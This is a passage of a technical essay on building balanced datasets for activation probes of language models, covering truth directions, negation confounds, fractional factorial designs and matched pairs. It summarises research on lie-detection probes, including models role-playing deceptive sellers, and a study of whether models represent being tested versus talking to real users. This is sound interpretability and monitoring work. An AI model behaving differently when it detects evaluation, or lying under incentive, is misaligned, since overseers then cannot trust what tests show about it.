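Here **μ** is the average for the statement's own collection. The affirmative and negated versions of a topic count as separate collections, so **μ** also includes the direct effect of polarity. The vector **g** is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. The vector **q** is what they call a polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Since *yz* is the match *m*, the last term is *m***q**. This means **q** points from statements that would be false without a "not" to statements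 that would be true without one.

They estimated both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. Along **g**, the AUROC for separating true from false statements was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along **q**, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected of a direction for match.

The failure of affirmative training follows from the equation. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ by 2(**g** + **q**), so a difference-of-means probe points along **g** + **q**. Among negated statements they differ by 2(**g** − **q**). The gap that the probe finds between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

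(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = ‖**g**‖² − ‖**q**‖²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if truth is represented more strongly than match, and in reverse if match is stronger. This is the constant-nuisance argument from the previous section, with match in place of the XOR.

Bürger and colleagues recommend training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Each class then contains as many matches as mismatches, so the **q** terms cancel and the difference between the class averages is 2**g**. Trained this way, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on unseen topics, and a difference-of-means probe reached 92.2%.

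Even then, one threshold does not quite suit both polarities, because negated statements sit at a slightly different position along **g**. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a probe that uses only **g** and a separate direction for polarity. It scored 93.9% on unseen topics, about the same as logistic regression, but did much better on a harder test. They had LLaMA3-8B play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, sometimes with an incentive to lie, and sorted its replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. The two-direction probe classified 93.8% of these correctly, the difference-of-means probe 90.5%, and logistic regression 79%, with large swings between training runs. All three were trained on both polarities. Logistic regression can put weight on any of the 4,096 coordinates, and some of its weight may have gone to patterns that predict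 truth only in short factual sentences, which balancing polarity does not remove.

Including negated statements in the training data has not worked for every probe either. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, report that the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested still failed on negated statements. Those probes were of other kinds. One was Azaria and Mitchell's neural network with hidden layers, and the other was contrast-consistent search, which learns without truth labels. The language models may also have differed in how clearly they represented truth at the layer probed.

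### Recovering the three directions without labels

Bürger and colleagues gave their method the truth and polarity of every statement. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recovered the directions with less information. For each city, they wrote the four kinds of sentence and recorded the activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They gave their method only the grouping of sentences by city.

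Summing the activations of the four sentences cancels truth, because two of the sentences are true and two are false. Match and polarity cancel for the same reason, while anything the four sentences share, such as the city, adds up. Single sentences therefore vary a lot along a direction that carries one of the three variables, while the sums vary little. Schouten and Bloem turned this into an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that here ranks directions by how much variation disappears in the sum.

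On cities held out for testing, the first direction separated true sentences from false ones, the second separated sentences by match (whether the statement without "not" is true), and the third separated them by polarity.

The mathematics guarantees part of this result. The method always returns perpendicular directions, and the average activations of four kinds of sentence can always be written as a constant plus one vector for each of truth, match and polarity, just as the four cell averages could be written as a sum of products. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the truth vector is large, or that the directions the method finds line up with single variables instead of mixtures. Here truth ranked first, meaning it accounted for more of the variation than match or polarity did. The evidence comes from one dataset on one model, and Schouten and Bloem present it as scatter plots.

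### Match in early layers, truth in later ones

The strength of truth relative to match depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both.

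Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues defined. To isolate this variation, they subtracted each collection's average and then averaged separately over its true and its false statements. The shares along the two directions are proportional to ‖**g**‖² and ‖**q**‖², so they predict what a probe trained on affirmative sentences will do on negated ones.

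| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Share along the truth direction **g** | Share along the match direction **q** | Predicted ranking of negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | close to chance |
| 16 | larger than match | falling | correct |

The predictions fit the probe results for the early and middle layers. They also fit what Bürger and colleagues reported for layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B, where true and false negated statements overlap along the affirmative truth direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace occurs at a transitional stage of the model's processing and is not universal.

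They also write that early probes capture surface features such as polarity, which seems slightly off. A probe that had learned polarity would give all affirmative sentences about the same score and could not separate the true ones from the false ones. The early probes separate them almost perfectly, so they must detect something close to the match between city and country, which takes knowledge of geography. A natural reading is that the model first looks up whether the city and country go together and only later combines the result with the "not". The layer-by-layer shares are consistent with this order but do not prove it.

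Accuracy on affirmative data does not reveal the problem, so a researcher can easily pick a bad layer. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) built a 2×2 design for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact as an affirmative truth, an affirmative falsehood, a negated truth and a negated falsehood. Vicidomini chose the 14th layer based on performance on the affirmative statements.

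| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to affirmative statements | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| Fitted to affirmative statements | negated statements | 0.079 |
| General truth direction | negated statements | 0.954 |

All three figures come from facts that Vicidomini held out of training. The cosine between the truth directions of the two polarities was −0.415, and it would be positive if truth were stronger than match. If **g** and **q** are perpendicular, this cosine equals (‖**g**‖² − ‖**q**‖²) / (‖**g**‖² + ‖**q**‖²), which makes match about 1.6 times as strong as truth. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so match still dominated halfway through this model, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B truth had overtaken match by layer 16 of 32. Probing a middle layer is therefore not a safe substitute for negated training data.

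Vicidomini also ran a method that finds the dominant direction in the differences between true and false sentences, using pairs of both polarities without polarity labels. The direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with **q** and only 0.157 with **g**. Each difference is **g** + **q** or **g** − **q**, up to a factor, so the dominant direction should be that of the longer vector. The result suggests that **q** is longer, which agrees with the negative cosine. Vicidomini describes the method as recovering the polarity direction, but by the identity above it recovers the direction for match.

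This affects the main design in the same study, which uses affirmative pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini chose them over pairs with "not" to keep polarity out of the truth signal. This works, but truth and match change together in every pair, so an axis fitted to them mixes the two. The 2×2 results come from a single author and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and replications on larger models would be useful.

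### When topic and polarity are mixed unevenly

Suppose a designer follows the remedy and collects 200 affirmative and 200 negated statements. Half of the statements are about geography and half about biology, but most of the negated ones are about biology. Within each combination of topic and polarity, half of the statements are true.

| Cell | Statements | True | Match agrees with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
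| Geography, affirmative | 150 | 75 | in all 150 |
| Geography, negated | 50 | 25 | in none |
| Biology, affirmative | 50 | 25 | in all 50 |
| Biology, negated | 150 | 75 | in none |

Truth is jointly balanced over topic and polarity, which are each split evenly. Match agrees with truth in exactly 200 of the 400 statements overall, but in 75% of the geography statements and only 25% of the biology statements. The remedy therefore leaves a confound, because a feature that equals match in geography and its opposite in biology would agree with truth in 300 of the 400 statements.

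If *t* is the topic, with +1 for geography and −1 for biology, this feature is *mt* = *yzt*. Its correlation with truth is E[*zt*], which is 0.5 here. Balancing polarity and topic separately does not ensure that this average is zero, so the dataset also needs even coverage of their combinations.

The activations contain such a feature whenever the model represents match a little differently in the two topics. Let the match direction be **q**₁ for geography and **q**₂ for biology. The contribution of match to the activations is then

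*m* · ½(**q**₁ + **q**₂) + *mt* · ½(**q**₁ − **q**₂)

so any difference between the two directions carries the three-way product. No special computation is necessary.

There is evidence that models differ by topic in this way. When Bürger and colleagues removed everything along **g** and **q** from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it learned failed on other topics. They concluded that activations contain topic-specific features that correlate with truth, so they drew equal numbers of statements from every collection. Each polarity of each topic was its own collection, so this also filled the cells evenly. Vicidomini's results also suggest that models differ by topic. On one dataset of facts, a single axis had an AUC of 0.792 and a full linear probe had 0.854. On a mixture of that dataset and another, the axis fell to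 0.638 while the full probe stayed at 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the axis's drop partly to a truth direction that varies with the material.

The formula for a probe with two inputs gives a rough estimate of the damage. If the three-way product and truth were each as strong as the noise, a correlation of 0.5 between them would give the product 0.29 times the weight of truth. Accuracy would be 89% on affirmative geography and negated biology and 75% on the other two cells, compared with 84% on all four cells with an evenly filled dataset. The real effect should be smaller, because the topic-specific part of a representation is probably weaker than the part the topics share.

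The original 400 statements have the opposite fault. Their cells are equal in size, but the labels within each cell are split 70/30. A match occurs in 140 of the 200 geography statements and in 60 of the 200 biology statements, so topic predicts match. Adding the negation of every statement could not correct this, because a statement and its negation have the same match. If each topic had started with as many matches as mismatches, adding the negations would have given every cell equal numbers of true and false statements.

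### An XOR that the model has reason to compute

All of this evidence concerns a useful combination, since truth can be computed from match and polarity. Match is also the XOR of truth and polarity, but the model presumably computes match first and does not derive it from truth. This would explain why the match direction is so strong, and why Marks's truth probe still worked when "Alice" was changed to "Bob" but failed when affirmative statements were changed to negated ones. The XOR of truth and name is not needed to compute anything else, so the model has no evident reason to amplify it.

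To find out whether a model uses such a combination, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect. Schouten and colleagues did this for truth itself in Llama 2 and OLMo models. They moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and checked whether the probe's output for a following sentence also changed. Their results suggest that these models draw inferences from earlier sentences partly by using truth directions.

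Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested an XOR directly in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their prompts paired an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", with a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and the model had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false, or cannot be determined. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree, that is, on the product of the two polarities. When the events differ, the answer is "cannot be determined" whatever the polarities.

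Of the seven models they tested, three passed 85% on all the preliminary tests, and they worked with two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct. For each model they searched for 64 directions that carry the product. They then ran two prompts and replaced only the part of the first prompt's activations along these directions with the corresponding part from the second. If the model relies on the product at that point, its answer should follow the second prompt's value. It did in more than 99% of cases in both models. The controls included prompts that flipped one polarity and prompts that flipped both, so directions that carried only one of the two polarities would have failed. Scrambling the 64 directions also lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than scrambling 64 random ones.

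The separate polarities of the two sentences were easiest to locate at layers 10 to 16, a little earlier than their product, which was easiest to locate at layers 12 and 18. The layer-wise study suggests the same order for match and truth, with the components appearing before their combination. Doan and colleagues found the directions using sentences with "did not", but the directions also worked at least 98% of the time on other forms, including "failed to", which contains no negation word.

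When the events are the same, the product of the polarities is also the answer, so the directions might represent the model's decision rather than an abstract comparison of polarities. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. It matters less for truth probes, since the model still has to compute the decision as an XOR of two features available in the text.

The most useful result for arbitrary XORs came when Doan and colleagues took the replacement from a prompt whose events differed and inserted it into one whose events were the same. If the model always computed the product of the polarities, a replacement with the same product should have left the answer unchanged. The answer changed in at least 86% of cases, compared with 2% to 15% when the replacement came from a prompt with matching events. So these directions did not reliably encode the product when the task did not use it.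 The model may not compute the product in that situation, or may represent it elsewhere. The search for directions had not included prompts with differing events.

This weakens the case for expecting strong XORs everywhere. It does not conflict with Marks's finding that probes can read useless XORs, because a readable XOR can be faint, as Marks's XOR of name and "not" was. Match is more salient than truth at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, but its salience does not reliably predict that of truth combined with topic, name or length. The algebra is the same for all of these XORs, but their strengths have to be measured. Until they are, a designer who can vary only a few properties alongside truth should begin with those that change what a statement claims, as negation does.

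## What full crossing costs, and cheaper designs

The simplest way to vary several properties alongside truth is to cross them all, with equal numbers of true and false texts in every cell. This gives both joint balance and even coverage (cells of equal size), but each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Six topics, two polarities and four length bins make 48 cells, and because each cell needs both true and false texts, the designer has 96 groups to fill.

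| Nuisance variables crossed | Cells | Groups (cells × 2 labels) | Texts at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 topics, 2 polarities, 4 length bins | 48 | 96 | 1,920 |
| … and 4 languages | 192 | 384 | 7,680 |
| … and 4 tones | 768 | 1,536 | 30,720 |
| … and 4 prompt styles | 3,072 | 6,144 | 122,880 |

The dataset McKenzie and colleagues built for their high-stakes probes has about 8,000 texts. Crossing its four languages, four lengths, four tones and five styles gives 320 cells, with an average of 25 texts each. But the texts are unevenly spread, with nearly five times as many in English as in French and nearly three times as many very short ones as long ones. If the four variables were independent, the largest cell (English, very short, casual, third person) would hold about 123 texts and the smallest (French, long, angry, written as a prompt) would hold about five, split between two labels.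 Crossing the dataset's 44 topics as well would give 14,080 cells, more than there are texts.

### Empty cells and length bins

Some cells are impossible to fill. "The city of Turin is in Italy" has seven words and its negation has eight. If a dataset consists of sentences like these, and "short" means up to seven words, then every affirmative sentence is short and every negated one is long. Two of the four combinations of length and polarity are empty, so length and polarity are the same variable in that dataset.

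One remedy is to leave gaps between the bins. McKenzie and colleagues asked for texts of about 20, 50, 100 or 200 words, so one extra "not" cannot move a text into another bin. Another remedy is to pad the affirmative sentences. For example, "The city of Turin is located in Italy" also has eight words.

Balancing true and false statements across length bins does not balance their lengths within each bin. If lengths are spread evenly over a bin ten words wide, the true statements could all fall in its upper half and the false ones in its lower half, and their average lengths would differ by five words. Halving the bin width halves this worst-case difference but doubles the number of cells. Keeping a few wide bins and matching true and false statements on exact length within each requires fewer cells.

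If one cell is empty, the dataset can still be jointly balanced, because each remaining cell holds both labels, but it no longer covers the combinations evenly. Suppose the designer can write short affirmative, long affirmative and long negated statements, but no short negated ones. With three equal cells, two thirds of the statements are affirmative, so match has a correlation of 1/3 with truth. Doubling the number of long negated statements balances polarity but makes three quarters of the statements long. Doubling them is probably still better for a truth probe, since models represent match strongly and the product of truth and length has no evident use. If only one label is possible in a cell, the designer should drop that cell.

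### Why random sampling is no cure

Labeling texts at random, instead of balancing every cell, leaves chance correlations that are small only in large datasets. If 1,000 texts vary in ten binary properties and are labeled by coin flip, the largest correlation between the label and any of the 1,023 products of these properties will usually be about 0.11, compared with about 0.17 for 400 texts. Chance correlations typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts, so reducing the largest to 0.01 would take about 120,000 texts.

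One correlation of 0.11 does little harm. In the two-input example with equal strengths, it lowers accuracy by a little over one percentage point where the combination misleads the probe. But a probe can add up many such correlations. If 1,000 texts fall at random into the 1,024 cells, about 386 cells stay empty and 377 receive a single text. Each of those 377 cells has only one label, so the nuisance variables determine the label completely there. Testing the probe on new data from the same source will expose chance patterns like these, because they do not recur, but it will not expose patterns that come from the way people wrote the texts, which do.

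Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign patients to treatments. *Comparison of Pocock and Simon's covariate-adaptive randomization procedures in clinical trials* warns that purely random assignment carries a substantial risk of chance imbalance when there are many influential factors.

### Joint balance is cheap, and even coverage is not

Joint balance requires equal shares of both labels in every cell the dataset uses, but it sets no minimum number of cells. A designer who uses *C* cells must fill 2*C* groups. A dataset of short affirmative English statements about geography has one cell and two groups, and it is jointly balanced if those groups are the same size.

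Such a dataset is poor because its nuisance variables never change, so a probe cannot distinguish truth from the product of truth with any of them. Covering all 2ᵏ cells evenly rules out every such product, but this requirement is the only reason the dataset must grow exponentially with k. A designer who only needs to rule out the products of truth with single variables and pairs of variables can use far fewer cells, if they are chosen correctly.

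### Eight cells instead of 128

Seven binary nuisance variables have 128 cells. The eight cells below are enough to balance every pair of variables.

| Cell | Topic | Polarity | Length | Language | Tone | Name | In quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | geography | affirmative | short | English | plain | Alice | yes |
| 2 | geography | affirmative | long | English | angry | Bob | no |
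| 3 | geography | negated | short | French | plain | Bob | no |
| 4 | geography | negated | long | French | angry | Alice | yes |
| 5 | biology | affirmative | short | French | angry | Alice | no |
| 6 | biology | affirmative | long | French | plain | Bob | yes |
| 7 | biology | negated | short | English | angry | Bob | yes |
| 8 | biology | negated | long | English | plain | Alice | no |

To build the table, code the first value in each column's top row as +1 and the other value as −1. Topic, polarity and length run through all eight combinations. The other four columns are products of these three:

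- language = topic × polarity
- tone = topic × length
- name = polarity × length
- quotation marks = topic × polarity × length

TIBCO's *How to Read the Aliases of Main Effects & Interactions Spreadsheet* lists the same four rules for adding four extra factors to an eight-run experiment. In any two columns of the table, each of the four combinations of values appears exactly twice. For instance, French and angry occur together in cells 4 and 5.

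The designer then writes equal numbers of true and false texts for every cell, so no combination of the seven variables predicts truth. This makes 16 groups. At 20 texts per group, that is 320 texts, compared with 5,120 for the full crossing. The product of truth with any one or two of the variables is also uncorrelated with truth.

Statisticians call this a *fractional factorial design* because it uses only a fraction of the possible combinations. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* gives an example of this size, with eight runs for seven factors, and notes that using fewer runs introduces confounding.

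### Aliasing and resolution

Two effects are *aliased* if the data cannot separate them. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example with four runs of a chemical process. The two runs at 250° both use 1.0% catalyst, and the two at 200° both use 1.5%, so if the yield differs between the two temperatures, nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst caused it.

In the eight cells, language equals topic × polarity, so topic × polarity × language is +1 in every cell. Products of this kind, which never change across a design, are known as *words*. The seven variables have 2⁷ − 1 = 127 products, and 15 of them are words:

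- seven products of three variables: topic–polarity–language, topic–length–tone, polarity–length–name, length–language–quotation, polarity–tone–quotation, topic–name–quotation and language–tone–name
- seven products of four variables
- the product of all seven

Multiplying truth by a word leaves its value unchanged in the eight training cells, so a probe trained on those cells could be tracking either truth or truth × topic × polarity × language. The two disagree in 64 of the 128 possible cells. If a model represented both equally strongly, the probe would do no better than chance in those 64.

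The *resolution* of a design is the length of its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral. *Creating clear designs* explains that in an ordinary experiment, a resolution III design can alias the effect of a single factor with the interaction of two others. A resolution IV design avoids this but can alias two-factor interactions with each other, and a resolution V design avoids both. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends resolution V if the budget allows it and IV if not, because III offers no protection against interactions.

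That advice is for experimenters who want to measure the effect of every factor. A probe designer cares only about the label, so it doesn't matter if the nuisance variables are aliased with one another, and following the standard ranking could mislead. Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs* lists a resolution IV design for eight factors in 16 runs. If truth is the eighth factor, the words of that design include products of truth with three nuisance variables, so those three variables together determine the label. Crossing the eight cells with both labels also uses 16 groups and has only resolution III, but it is better for a probe because truth is aliased only with products that contain truth itself and at least three nuisance variables.

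Rohin Shah's reasoning about XORs suggests that models represent such large products weakly. Products that include polarity may be an exception, because truth × polarity is match. Truth × topic × polarity × language is therefore also match × topic × language, a product of only three variables, and match can be very salient. Three of the seven three-variable words contain polarity.

Adding the mirror image of every cell removes this problem. The mirror image of cell 1 is a long, angry, negated French statement about biology, from Bob and without quotation marks. Mirroring reverses the sign of every word with an odd number of variables, so those words average zero over the 16 cells. Only the seven four-variable words remain. The resulting design has resolution IV and uses 32 groups, or 640 texts.

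The number of cells grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

| Cells | Most binary variables with every pair balanced (III) | Most with every triple balanced (IV) | Texts at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 320 |
| 16 | 15 | 8 | 640 |
| 32 | 31 | 16 | 1,280 |

### Variables with four values

Similar designs exist for variables with more than two values. Four languages, four tones, four styles and four lengths have 256 combinations, but 16 of them are enough to pair every value of each variable with every value of the others exactly once.

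| | Casual | Polite | Angry | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | question, very short | reply, medium | statement, long | prompt, short |
| French | reply, short | question, long | prompt, medium | statement, very short |
| German | statement, medium | prompt, very short | question, short | reply, long |
| Hindi | prompt, long | statement, short | reply, very short | question, medium |

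Each style and each length occurs once in every row and once in every column, and no combination of style and length occurs twice. Crossing these 16 cells with the six topics, two polarities and two labels gives 384 groups, or 7,680 texts at 20 per group. That is a sixteenth of the 123,000 texts in the full design and slightly fewer than McKenzie and colleagues generated. The drawback is that each cell has only one style and one length. Every angry English text is a long statement, for example, so the data cannot show whether a probe would work on a short angry question in English.

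### Matched pairs

Unlike the designs above, a *matched pair* does not require a list of nuisance variables. The designer writes a text, makes the smallest edit that changes its label, and includes both versions. The two versions share every property that the edit preserves, including ones nobody thought to list. Each pair therefore puts one true and one false text into the same cell for any cells defined by those properties, so the dataset is jointly balanced over all of them.

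Subtracting the activations of the false version from those of the true version removes everything that does not depend on the label, but it leaves the product of truth and any nuisance variable *z*. As with affirmative and negated statements, this product averages to zero over the pairs only if half of them have *z* = +1. Matched pairs therefore provide joint balance, but the designer still has to spread them over different cells to get coverage.

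*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 matched pairs to find out whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. One text in a pair might contain "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The two are alike in style, length and topic. For each layer, Heidari and colleagues averaged the 16 differences in last-token activations to get a direction, then used it to separate real conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark. In each of the six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, which random directions did not match.

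The two wordings differ both in whether the model is being tested and in whether it is talking to an AI, since the user is presumably a person and the evaluator is an AI. The direction may therefore partly represent the involvement of an AI. Adding "You are talking to a human evaluator:" and "You are talking to an AI agent that needs help:" would separate the two. Averaging over the 16 pairs reduces only the effects peculiar to single pairs. If those effects are unrelated to each other, averaging shrinks their combined length to about a quarter of what one pair would contribute, but anything all 16 edits have in common remains at full strength.

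Matching within the training pairs also doesn't make them match the test data. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the real conversations and the benchmark prompts differ in topic, style and length. They think such features are unlikely to dominate the direction, since the pairs hold style and content fixed. That is reasonable for properties that simply add to the activations. But at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the prompts in reverse. An interaction between the label and a property that was constant in the pairs could cause this, but so could other things, and the study did not test for it. Sixteen pairs, one in each of the 16 mirrored cells, would be enough to vary seven nuisance variables at resolution IV.

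Edits can introduce other confounds too. If the false version of a statement always replaces the country with "Spain", a probe can learn that "Spain" means false. Swapping in both directions prevents this. Turin appears with Italy (true) and Spain (false), and Seville with Spain (true) and Italy (false), so each country occurs equally often with both labels. Swapping the country still changes whether the city and country match along with whether the statement is true, so a truth dataset also needs equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs.

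Asking a language model for "similar" texts gives a looser match. In one GPT-4o pair from McKenzie and colleagues, both texts are questions from an anxious writer. One is about how a coastal town can gather evidence against a chemical plant that dumps waste into the sea, and the other is about how a teacher can revive interest in a school composting project. The two texts belong to the same cell but share few words, so a classifier that counts words can still separate many such pairs.

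### How many texts each cell needs

The figure of 20 texts per group was an assumption. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many training texts three probes need. The probes detected high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training texts. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 texts at a time and tested them on 14 separate collections, each a different kind of conversation. Most of the results concern Gemma-3-27B-IT.

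Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC to find its *half-gain size*, the number of training texts at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median was 22 texts for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes alike, and 164 for the instruction-following probes. When the models that wrote the texts had a detailed prompt, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction-following probes. The curve's concept and collection accounted for 42–45% of the variance in half-gain size, while the writing model, probed model and prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

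The gap between the concepts nearly disappeared when a probe trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on. The half-gain size was then 7 texts for high-stakes and harmful replies and about 11 for instruction-following. The concepts differed instead in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. In Checkervarty's tests on generated texts, the transfer AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following.

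Checkervarty turns this score into a rule for budgeting. If a concept has *K* kinds and a transfer AUROC of *T*, the whole mixture needs about

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many texts as a single kind. If *T* is 1, one kind teaches the probe everything and *R* is 1. If *T* is 0.5, the kinds teach nothing about each other and *R* is *K*. Applying the rule to the median scores on real conversations gives figures close to the measured ones.

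| Concept | Kinds | Transfer AUROC | Multiplier from the rule | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Follows the instruction | 6 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The rule is less accurate for single collections. It was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 collections with real texts and 8 of 13 with generated texts.

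In the terms used for XORs, the kind of conversation is a nuisance variable with several values. A low transfer score suggests that the label's direction differs between kinds, so the designer should cover every kind. But Checkervarty's kinds differ in several ways at once, so a low score does not identify the variable responsible. Some pairs also contain an easy clue. In one instruction-following collection, the reply that fails the instruction is always a templated refusal, and a probe that learned to detect the template would transfer badly to collections without refusals.

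More texts did not always help. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training texts from a general prompt that only defined the concept, the AUROC of instruction probes fell from 0.78 with 80 texts to 0.71 with 590, possibly because the probes learned more about Llama's writing style from the larger sets. Probes trained on real texts of the right kind reached 0.99 or above, while those trained on generated texts levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. It therefore seems better to cover more cells and write more realistic texts than to add a hundred similar texts to a cell.

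The study covers only three concepts and, for most experiments, one type of probe. It also used real conversations from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training, so a designer with no real data might need more texts than these figures suggest. Still, around 20 texts for each cell and label looks like more than enough if the cells resemble those in the study.

### What clinical trials learned about running out of cells

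Doctors who run clinical trials want treated and untreated patients to be alike in age, disease stage and other factors that affect recovery. Here the treatment corresponds to the label, and a cell is called a *stratum*. The usual method is to balance the treatments within each stratum, but Pocock and Simon (1975), in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors*, pointed out that this fails once the number of strata approaches the number of patients. They proposed balancing each factor separately. For each new patient, their procedure counts the treatments given to earlier patients in the same age group, then to those at the same disease stage, and so on, and favours the treatment that would reduce the imbalances. Donald Taves had described a similar method, called *minimization*, in 1974.

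More than 500 trials used the method between 1989 and 2008. According to *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, it balances the factors better than simple random assignment in trials with fewer than about 1,000 patients.

Pocock and Simon's procedure is a form of marginal balancing, and it has the same weakness in clinical trials that marginal balancing has in probing datasets. Hu and Zhang (2020), in *On the Theory of Covariate-Adaptive Designs*, proved that the imbalance for each factor stays bounded as the number of patients *n* grows, while the imbalance within each stratum grows in proportion to √*n*. With four times as many patients, the difference in patient numbers between the treatments within a stratum is typically twice as large. That difference shrinks as a share of the stratum, but no faster than it would if patients were assigned by coin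 flip.

The solution is to count the imbalance within the stratum as well. Hu and Hu (2012), in *Asymptotic properties of covariate-adaptive randomization*, introduced a procedure that weights the imbalance overall, for each factor and within the stratum, but they needed restrictive conditions to prove that it works. Hu and Zhang removed these conditions and showed that any positive weight on the stratum keeps its imbalance bounded. They suggest a stratum weight of one half if the strata are well filled, and 1/(*I* + 1) if there are many strata, where *I* is the number of factors.

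A dataset builder can use this procedure to decide whether the next text should be true or false. Suppose the next statement will be a short, negated one about geography, and the counts so far are:

| Texts that share this property | True minus false |
|---|---|
| Geography | +2 |
| Negated | −1 |
| Short | 0 |
| Geography, negated and short | −3 |

The average of the first three rows is +1/3, so Pocock and Simon's method, with equal weights, would favour a false statement, taking the cell from −3 to −4. Including the cell with the same weight as the others brings the average to −0.5, so the builder should write a true statement. In a trial, the procedure only makes the favoured treatment more likely, because doctors who could predict the next assignment might choose patients accordingly, but a dataset builder can always use the favoured label.

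Not all trial researchers think it is worth balancing within strata. *How to Balance Prognostic Factors in Controlled Phase II Trials* analysed trials in digestive cancers and found that minimization reduced imbalance for single factors but appeared to increase it within strata. The paper acknowledges that imbalance within a stratum can bias the results through an interaction between two factors, but considers single-factor imbalance more important in trials of this size.

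Ignoring the cells is harder to justify in a probing dataset than in a trial. A trial assigns treatments partly at random, so any imbalance left within the strata is due to chance and fades as the trial grows. In a probing dataset, the label of a text depends on what someone wrote, so collecting 40,000 statements in the same way as the original 400 would reproduce the 70/30 split in every cell.

### A procedure for choosing what to balance

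1. Write down the label and the nuisance variables. Leave out any variable that, together with the others, determines the label, as match does for truth once polarity is on the list.
2. Give each variable as few values as the purpose of the probe allows, with gaps between length bins. Try to write one true and one false text for the unusual cells, and drop any cell that admits only one label.
3. Write about ten matched pairs for each value of each variable, keeping the other variables as varied as possible. Train a probe on one value, test it on the others, and then reverse the roles. If the transfer is poor, mark the variable as one that interacts with the label. Mark polarity in any case if the label is truth.
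4. Cross the marked variables fully with one another if there are only two or three. If there are more, choose a fractional design for them with resolution IV or higher.
5. Put the remaining variables into a fractional design with at least resolution III. List its words, and assign the variables to columns so that the shortest words do not contain variables that the model might plausibly combine, such as language and tone.
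6. Cross the two designs and count the groups. If there are too many to fill with 10 to 20 texts each, remove a value or hold a variable constant, and record that the probe is untested outside it.
7. Fill each cell with matched pairs, using several kinds of edit, and swap words in both directions. If the texts come from an existing collection and pairs are impossible, choose them one at a time with the weighted procedure from clinical trials, giving some weight to the cell.
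8. Keep the list of words with the dataset. These are the combinations that the design leaves aliased with the label, so they should be the first ones to test on new texts.

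## Checking a dataset for leftover combinations

The procedure above produces a list of the combinations that the design leaves aliased with the label. Most probing datasets come without such a list, and filtering the texts afterwards can unbalance even a careful design. The first check takes the least compute because it uses only the nuisance variables and needs no language model. The later checks need a trained probe and find problems that the first one misses.

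### Predicting the label from the nuisance variables

A *nuisance-only baseline* is a classifier that takes only the nuisance variables of each text as input. If it beats chance on held-out texts, a probe could also beat chance without detecting its target property.

The baseline has to be able to use combinations of attributes. On the 400 statements, logistic regression on topic and polarity without an interaction term scores 50%. A *cell-majority* rule, which predicts the more common label among the training texts in each combination of topic and polarity, scores 70% because it can capture the XOR.

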